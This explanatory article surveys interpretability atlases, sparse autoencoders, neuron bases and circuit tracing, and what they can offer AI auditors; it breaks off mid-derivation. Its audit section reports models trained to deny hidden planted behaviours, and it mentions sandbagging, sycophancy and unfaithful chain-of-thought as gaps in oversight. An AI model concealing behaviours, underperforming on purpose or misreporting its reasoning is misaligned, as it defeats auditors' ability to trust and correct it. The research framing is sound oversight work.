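# Maps of model circuits and AI oversight: what interpretability atlases can and cannot show

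## What is a map of a model's circuits, and what would overseers use it for?

An interpretability atlas is a standing, labelled catalogue of the parts inside a neural network. It also records the connections through which those parts produce behaviour, where researchers have traced them. The atlases that matter for AI oversight describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. They are products of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network does by finding the computations inside it. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

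### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write each layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

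$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x)$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x$ is the running list of numbers at each token position, known as the residual stream. The attention block moves information between positions, so that a word late in a sentence can draw on an earlier one. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token from them (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). It then repeats the process with the new token added to the text.

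The numbers a model computes along the way are its activations. Because every block adds its output to the same stream, a researcher can treat a word's final score as roughly a sum of contributions from earlier blocks and identify which blocks raised it. Most of the methods below depend on that property.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is a single computing unit in one of the model's own layers, usually a feed-forward layer. One set of weights determines which pattern in the residual stream activates it, and another determines what it adds to the stream when active. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia, a family of openly available models. The smallest has about 12,000 neurons, and the largest one tested had about 524,000. Some of these neurons are easy to label, such as one that is active on French text and almost nowhere else.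 Others respond to many unrelated phrases, such as one in the smallest model that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

For this reason, most current maps list features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space, or weighted combination of neurons, that researchers take to represent one concept or function. They commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Anthropic reported in 2024 that one feature in its Claude 3 Sonnet model was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian, and on a picture of the bridge. Unlike neurons, which are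 part of the architecture, features are, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The model also used a shorter route that skipped the Texas step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step influences the model's answer to this prompt.

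### Ablation, steering and probes

Swapping Texas for California is an intervention, a deliberate change to activations while the model runs. The simplest intervention is ablation, or switching a unit off. Gurnee and colleagues held a French neuron at zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, the error on French text rose by 8 per cent on average, while it barely changed on other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2 per cent. So a unit can be labelled accurately and still account for very little of how a large model processes French.

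In steering, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it, and observes how the output changes. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge. It also mentioned the bridge in almost every other answer. Anthropic made this version available to the public for 24 hours. Its researchers took the steering result as a sign that the feature shapes the model's behaviour and does not merely accompany certain words in the input.

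A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations without changing them. To build one for language, a researcher runs documents in several languages through the model, saves the activations, labels each set with its language, and trains the classifier to predict the label. The choice of examples strongly affects what the probe learns. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe meant to detect politicians, which may learn to detect people in general if its training data contain only politicians' names and random words. A working probe shows that the information is present at that point in the model, but not whether the model uses it.

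### What makes a map an atlas

The Dallas study produced an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. Each new prompt needs its own graph. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

An atlas is meant to be ready before anyone has a particular question about the model. Its makers index the model's units so that two people can look up the same entry. They intend the entries to be reused on new prompts, and perhaps on new models, and they try to cover much of the network rather than only the parts behind one behaviour. An atlas can meet each of these aims to a greater or lesser degree. Anthropic described the millions of features it extracted from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet as "a rough conceptual map". It said that they were a small subset of the concepts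 the model had learned, that a full set would have cost too much to find, and that the circuits that used them were still unknown.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, present an atlas designed to be reused. They train one dictionary of 65,536 features jointly on a panel of four open models and interpret it once. To add a newly released model, they run a single fitting step that estimates how the shared features combine to reproduce the new model's activations. Each entry contains an index number, a measure of how strongly each model in the panel uses the feature, the prompts and token positions where the feature is most active, and a short description written by a language model. Wu and Che treat the description as a hypothesis until held-out examples, altered prompts and interventions have supported it. The entries describe individual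 features but not the connections between them, so the atlas is not yet a map of circuits.

### Where the idea came from

The word "atlas" comes from work on image models. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, which they couldn't get by looking at one image at a time. They ran a million photographs through the network and kept one activation vector from each, taken at a random spot in the picture. An algorithm then laid the vectors out on a flat surface with similar ones close together. They drew a grid over the surface, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated a synthetic picture of what would produce each average. The result was a zoomable map on which animal heads shade into fur, then legs, then sand and water.

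The sheet also revealed a weakness that nobody had known to look for. Comparing the regions that supported "grey whale" and "great white shark", Carter and colleagues noticed a detector that seemed to respond to both a shark's teeth and pink mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark instead. They tested ten patches designed this way on 1,000 images each, and the network switched to the intended category in about two cases out of five.

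Carter and colleagues acknowledged that an atlas of this kind can show only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, that it loses most of the connections between its regions, and that atlases of even slightly different models are hard to compare.

A year later, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) moved from overviews to the connections between features. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions; that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously; and that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They supported the first two with worked examples from InceptionV1, including a car detector that responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They called their evidence for the third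 claim, universality, "anecdotal". It consisted of a few simple features, such as curve detectors, that had turned up in several image networks.

The sort of atlas worth making depends on universality. If it held strongly, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers could hope to catalogue a "periodic table of visual features" across models. If it mostly failed, they would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. From the end of 2021, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* extended this programme to language models, where the question is more pressing because new versions arrive quickly.

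### Why auditors want to look inside

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend. The obvious way to conduct one is to question the model and watch what it does. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows one weakness of questioning. It describes 56 test models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or excessive deference to users. At first, many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked. After further training not to admit it, they did so far less often but still behaved as before. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a behaviour, at least where training has rewarded denial.

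Behavioural tests have gaps too. Sharkey and colleagues mention sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, and sycophancy, in which it fits its answers to the user's beliefs. In both cases the answers can look acceptable even though the reason for them is not. Some behaviour may also appear only in situations that no tester thought of.

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that auditors can read, before they answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) points to a growing body of work in which models omitted the true causes of their decisions, and adds that researchers still find it difficult to predict when this will happen. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), however, cites a broad set of tests by Guan and colleagues in which the reasoning of frontier models was fairly easy to monitor,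 though it warns that such stress tests have mostly covered explicit influences on the model, not subtler ones. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), one developer's automated audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, with better results in its more powerful models. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but auditors have grounds for wanting a second source that does not depend on the model's own account.

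Activations are the candidate. Auditors call methods that use them white-box, as against black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs.

### Six uses for a map

Overseers here include a developer's own safety staff, outside auditors and regulators. At a minimum, a map could help them decide what to test, since an auditor has time to try only a small fraction of the possible prompts. For example, Anthropic found features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to power-seeking, manipulation and secrecy. The presence of such a feature does not show that the model will behave that way, as the company stressed about a feature for sycophantic praise, but it can suggest a test, just as the region with baseball stitching in the image atlas suggested an experiment.

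A map could also help explain a behaviour that someone has already seen. Wu and Che imagine a new model that refuses requests unevenly across social groups. An auditor wants to know whether the cause is common to most models, shared within one family, or specific to this model, which could indicate a hidden objective. Each cause would need a different fix. The auditor would use an atlas to look up which features are active on the affected prompts and which other models use them, then ablate those features to see whether the disparity shrinks.

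Overseers could also use a map to compare versions of a model. Developers keep adapting models after release through additional training, called fine-tuning, which can have unintended side effects. If the old and new versions share a set of coordinates, a reviewer can list the features that have strengthened, weakened or newly appeared, and concentrate on those. Otherwise, each version needs its own dictionary and a new round of labelling.

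Overseers could also use the same information to monitor live conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes that read activations in Google's deployed Gemini models to detect misuse outperformed language models given the same task, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live systems, notes that a probe can in principle flag a response before the model has produced the problematic words, and the software can then abort it. Such probes do not need an atlas, because their builders train them on labelled examples, but an atlas might identify further internal signals to watch.

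Outside auditors might use an atlas as a shared reference. At present, two teams examining different models, or even the same one, may each train their own dictionary and end up with features that do not correspond. With a published atlas that has fixed index numbers, one team could name the feature its finding depends on, and another could repeat the test. Wu and Che have this in mind when they ask for coordinates in which different models "compare on equal footing".

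The most ambitious use is to support a claim that a model is safe. Developers increasingly make such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Interpretability could contribute the finding that a search of the model's internals showed no sign of sabotage or deception. Sharkey and colleagues describe a stronger form of this argument, called "enumerative safety". If researchers could break a network down into all its components and recognise each of them even roughly, they might establish that none has to do with, say, biological weapons, and infer that the model probably cannot help anyone make one. That argument requires a complete catalogue of components, whereas an auditor who only wants to know where to look can work with a few correct entries.

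## What should the units on the map be?

Anyone who builds an atlas has to decide what counts as one entry. Neurons are the obvious candidates, because they are already part of the model and each has a fixed location. Most researchers turned instead to features from sparse autoencoders, but in the autumn of 2026 several of them argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

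The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to the image network InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A label for such a neuron has to list each thing it responds to. A circuit diagram that includes the neuron is also hard to read, because when the neuron excites a later unit, the diagram doesn't show whether a cat or a car was responsible.

The usual explanation, superposition, has a more exact form. It occurs, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, when a network linearly represents more features than its activations have dimensions. "Linearly" means that the activation vector $h$ is a weighted sum of feature directions:

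$$h = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_F d_F$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $F$ is larger than the number of entries in $h$. A space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap.

A toy case shows why a network might tolerate the overlap. Suppose it has two numbers to work with and stores three features, A, B and C, as arrows 120 degrees apart. To read A, a later layer measures how far the activation points along A's arrow, which gives

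$$z_A - \tfrac{1}{2} z_B - \tfrac{1}{2} z_C$$

If only A is active, the reading for A is correct. If only B is active, the reading is negative, but a unit that ignores negative values outputs zero, which is also correct. If both are fully active, the reading is half what it should be. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a network can fit far more directions with far less overlap.

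If the feature directions do not line up with individual neurons, each neuron takes part in many features and looks polysemantic. On this view, the directions are the natural units, and researchers must find them before they can draw a readable map.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions and their strengths from the activations alone. Its training data are activation vectors that researchers save from one place in the model while the model reads a large body of text. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, an encoder first turns each vector into a sparse code $z$:

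$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern. The encoder measures how well $h$ matches each pattern and adds an offset, and the function $\sigma$ then sets the weak matches to zero. The code has one entry for every feature in the dictionary, and nearly all of the entries are zero for any given token. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

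$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is a sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha \, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the entries in $z$, weighted by $\alpha$. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more features than $h$ has numbers could copy its input perfectly without revealing anything about it. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed rule, such as the TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

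In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a model whose residual stream has 768 numbers per token. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, but each averaged only about 35 to 44 active features per token. The average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionaries grew.

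Raw errors are hard to compare between layers and models, because some activations vary more than others. Researchers therefore often report the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\sum \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

The sums run over a sample of tokens, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always guessing the average.

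Even when an SAE's FVU is low, the model can perform much worse on its reconstructions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time usually made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, agreed that the effect was real but thought it was hard to convert into computing power well. The atlas has no entries for the part of the activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, even though the model uses some of it.

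### One model, many dictionaries

The loss rewards a short, accurate description of the activations, whether or not it captures the concepts the model uses. Several experiments show that a description can score well on the loss and still miss those concepts.

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAE features are "canonical", meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further. A familiar difficulty is feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. If splitting were the only difference between small and large dictionaries, a mapmaker could treat dictionary size as a zoom level.

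Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries simply zoom in on the features of smaller ones by moving single features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which was now represented twice. They found features of both kinds. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Some features in the larger dictionaries also resembled several features in a smaller one, which zooming in would not produce.

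The sparsity penalty can explain those mixtures. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and need only one. The second description is sparser, so training favours it, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

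Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German and "words starting with a capital E", among others. These second-level features explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions (an FVU of about 0.45). This is enough evidence that many features are not elementary, but it does not identify the elementary units.

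Even at a fixed size, a dictionary depends on chance, because training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder patterns and the decoder directions (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular). Only 30 per cent of features were shared between dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent between dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each one still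 appeared in none of the others. An older design with a sparsity penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK did.

Gerasimov and colleagues reached a milder conclusion after training 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another dictionary about 75 per cent of the time. Most features appeared in nearly every dictionary, while a smaller group appeared in almost none. Their matching rule was somewhat looser, but the higher figure is probably due more to the small model and dictionary size, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap shrinks as dictionaries grow. This is a problem for atlases of frontier models, which need very large dictionaries.

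The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of stable and unstable features, using four times as many unstable ones because these are active less often. Losing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space each time.

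This makes the instability less alarming for a general overview, but the instability is still a problem for some audits. Unstable features tended to respond to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words or particular punctuation. An auditor who suspects that a specific string triggers hidden behaviour is looking for such a pattern, and one dictionary may represent it with a single feature while another spreads it across several. An auditor who doesn't find a concept in an atlas therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks it.

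### Where the labels come from

Neurons and SAE latents don't come with labels. An atlas can have millions of entries, so people use language models to write them. They run a large body of text through the model being mapped and record where each unit is active. They then show another language model a set of passages, with the strength of the activation marked, and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this step.

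Paulo and Belrose scored labels with a detection test, in which a judge model reads only the label and has to pick out the passages on which the unit was active from 100 active and 100 inactive ones. Labels for their 32,000-feature dictionaries averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter scored below 0.62. Some features that existed in only one dictionary scored well. A label about abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases reached 0.865, while the nearest feature in the dictionary trained from the other seed responded to scattered characters inside longer words. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model needs a feature, or even that another dictionary would contain it.

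There are further reasons to treat a label as a hypothesis. It summarises only the passages that somebody collected, usually those with the strongest activations. Units in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can also get plausible labels. A label based on what activates a unit can also miss how the unit affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when this neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron would seem polysemantic to someone who compared only its inputs, even though it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

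### The case for the model's own neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation from the start. The essay carried weight because Cammarata had helped discover the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons, and the researchers concluded that the network was storing the signal there for later layers to recover. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that nothing in the later layers reads that combination of neurons.

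Cammarata also compared versions of an improved InceptionV1 that differed 300-fold in size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were at work, they should have responded to more unrelated things instead. On this account, much of the remaining polysemanticity comes from neurons that start by detecting one thing and later respond to related things too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

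The essay's most quoted numbers concern Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron in this kind of model can be strongly positive, which adds its output direction to the residual stream, or strongly negative, which subtracts it. The two signs can have different jobs, so Cammarata counts them separately and calls them poles. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

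The two figures come from different models and different tests, so the change from 1.7 to 90 does not measure progress. Cammarata calls the new audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata also says that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one thing or several is partly a matter of taste.

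Other groups' results support parts of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that neurons in feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not show that a neuron always contributes the same concept, since it could still contribute different ones on different inputs.

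Older networks provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) were more complete and easier to understand than explanations based on neurons. Cammarata blames outdated architectures for much of the mess in early models, so this result does not settle the question for current language models.

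### What Goodfire's tests measure

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feed-forward layer in such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

Their sparsity test measures how much of the network's activity the model needs for ordinary prediction. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero. The loss, the model's average error in predicting text, rose by 2.9 per cent. Because they removed all the weak activations together, the result rules out the worry that many small contributions add up to something large on typical text.

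It is much weaker evidence about unusual text. If a behaviour affects one token in a hundred thousand, a model could lose it entirely without visibly changing the average. Bushnaq's warning about SAEs also applies here, since a small rise in loss can correspond to a considerable amount of training. The 92.2 per cent also excludes an additional expert that is active on every token, which the test did not touch. A follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), calculates that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons, rather than 7.8 per cent, when this expert is counted. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12 per cent is enough to stay within the same loss.

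inneratom-ai then ran the test on 23 open models. Within each family of ordinary, single-network models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For someone who has to read the resulting map, the number matters more than the share.

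The remaining tests concern descriptions. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because random text is rarely related to what the neuron responds to. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the descriptions "Colorado", "American states" and "places with mountains" would all do quite well. Telling them apart would require similar passages, such as ones about Utah. Random text would also rarely reveal that a description leaves out something else the neuron responds to. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues discuss responds to Colorado and, in rare cases, to "tornado".

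In a more demanding test, the researchers checked whether a description could stand in for the neuron. They ablated the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that the judge had simulated, token by token, from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could undo. To do well, a description has to predict roughly how strongly the neuron fires, as well as when. But the test covers only passages where the neuron is highly active. In another test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons.

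Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations because most of a neuron's influence comes from the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their descriptions therefore cover the activations that account for most of the neurons' influence on common text, while the weak activations in the middle of the range remain largely unlabelled.

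The choice of text matters for strong activations too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability was meant to anticipate behaviour in new situations. It suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An auditor would care most about the jailbreaks.

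### The dispute over the neuron claim

The essay drew some ecstatic reactions and blunt criticism. MIT Technology Review reported the main objections, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. He also promised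 technical results.

Those results partly answer Potts, because the November paper replaced an informal estimate with repeatable experiments, and one group has already repeated the sparsity test. Potts also repeats complaints about the alternative in *Methodological disaster zone*, namely that training SAEs is more art than science and that they do worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

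Hilton's objection still holds despite the paper. Even if a neuron has one clear job, the computation it performs with hundreds of thousands of other neurons active on the same token can remain unexplained. The 90 per cent figure is about individual neurons, and labelling those is not enough to understand the model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) summarises a similar complaint from Nanda, that the claim stretches "readable" too far.

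Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. It publishes its research, including *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), on a site that also advertises Silico, an interpretability product with versions for language models, life sciences and robotics. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a good reason to value replications by people who don't sell the tools, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

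Neurons have practical advantages for an atlas, whichever side of the argument is right. They need no second network, so they introduce no reconstruction error and do not vary with a random seed. Two auditors of the same model can also refer to a neuron by its layer and number. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

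Neurons cover only the feed-forward blocks, though, so a map of them leaves out what attention moves between positions and how the residual stream stores the results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks the two sides may be looking at different parts of the model. The residual stream has to compress much more than the neurons do, so it probably uses something like superposition, while the neurons probably do not. If so, a good atlas would list neurons for the feed-forward blocks and learned directions for the residual stream.

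Not everyone accepts even that division. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still described neurons as polysemantic. It also described a problem that better units would not solve. Units in different layers communicate through the residual stream, which is too narrow to give each pair a separate channel, so unrelated units can have a large weight between them. Even with a perfect list of units, a mapmaker would have to work out which of the apparent connections the model uses.

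## How are the connections between units traced?

Anthropic's circuit-tracing method finds connections on one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Circuit Tracing* on a small research model with 18 layers. Lindsey and colleagues then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the Dallas example comes from that work. Researchers replace part of the model with a more readable substitute, trace the connections in the substitute, and then test them on the original model.

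### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder only lists the features present at one point in a model. A transcoder is a related network that describes how a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) turns earlier features into later ones. It takes the same input as the block and learns to predict the block's output, using a few active features from a large dictionary. It can then replace the block. As in a sparse autoencoder, each feature has an encoder pattern and a decoder direction, which here is what the feature adds to the residual stream. How strongly one feature drives a later one depends on how well the first feature's decoder direction matches the second's encoder pattern.

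Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the feed-forward block. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The training loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

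The cross-layer design shortens the graphs because models often repeat a step over many layers. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves the model to supply the country for Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But it hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model contains that loop, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

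The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had an error of 11.5 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of that model's feed-forward blocks with this transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original's in only half of their test cases. They had excluded easy cases, in which the original model was more than 80 per cent confident.

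### Building a graph for one prompt

The substitute matches the original model only half the time, which is not good enough for studying the original, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record its activations. At every layer and token position, they add an error term to the substitute, equal to the original block's output minus the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention patterns, which specify how much each token position draws on each earlier one, and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their recorded values.

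The corrected substitute reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. This is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the substitute works in the same way. The benefit is that everything between one feature and the next is now multiplication by constants and addition. The strength of an edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

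where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the connection weight. The weight adds up all the direct routes from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, whether through the residual stream alone or through the fixed attention patterns. Sources can be features, the tokens of the prompt, or error terms. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

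To illustrate what an edge predicts, suppose a target feature receives a total input of 1.0 from three features and an error term. Source A has an activation of 2.0 and a connection weight of 0.4, so it contributes 0.8.

| Source | Contribution | After ablating A |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Feature B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Feature C | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Error term | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total input to the target | 1.0 | 0.2 |

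The graph predicts that ablating A will cut the target's input to 0.2. If the target's threshold is 0.5, the target will switch off, and every later feature that depends on it will lose its contribution. The prediction assumes that the error term stays at 0.1 and that attention doesn't change, but both could change in the original model.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They first convert the inputs to each node into shares of the total, ignoring signs. In the example the total is 1.4, so A's share is 0.8 / 1.4, or 57 per cent. If $S$ is the table of all these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

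$$B = S + S^2 + S^3 + \dots$$

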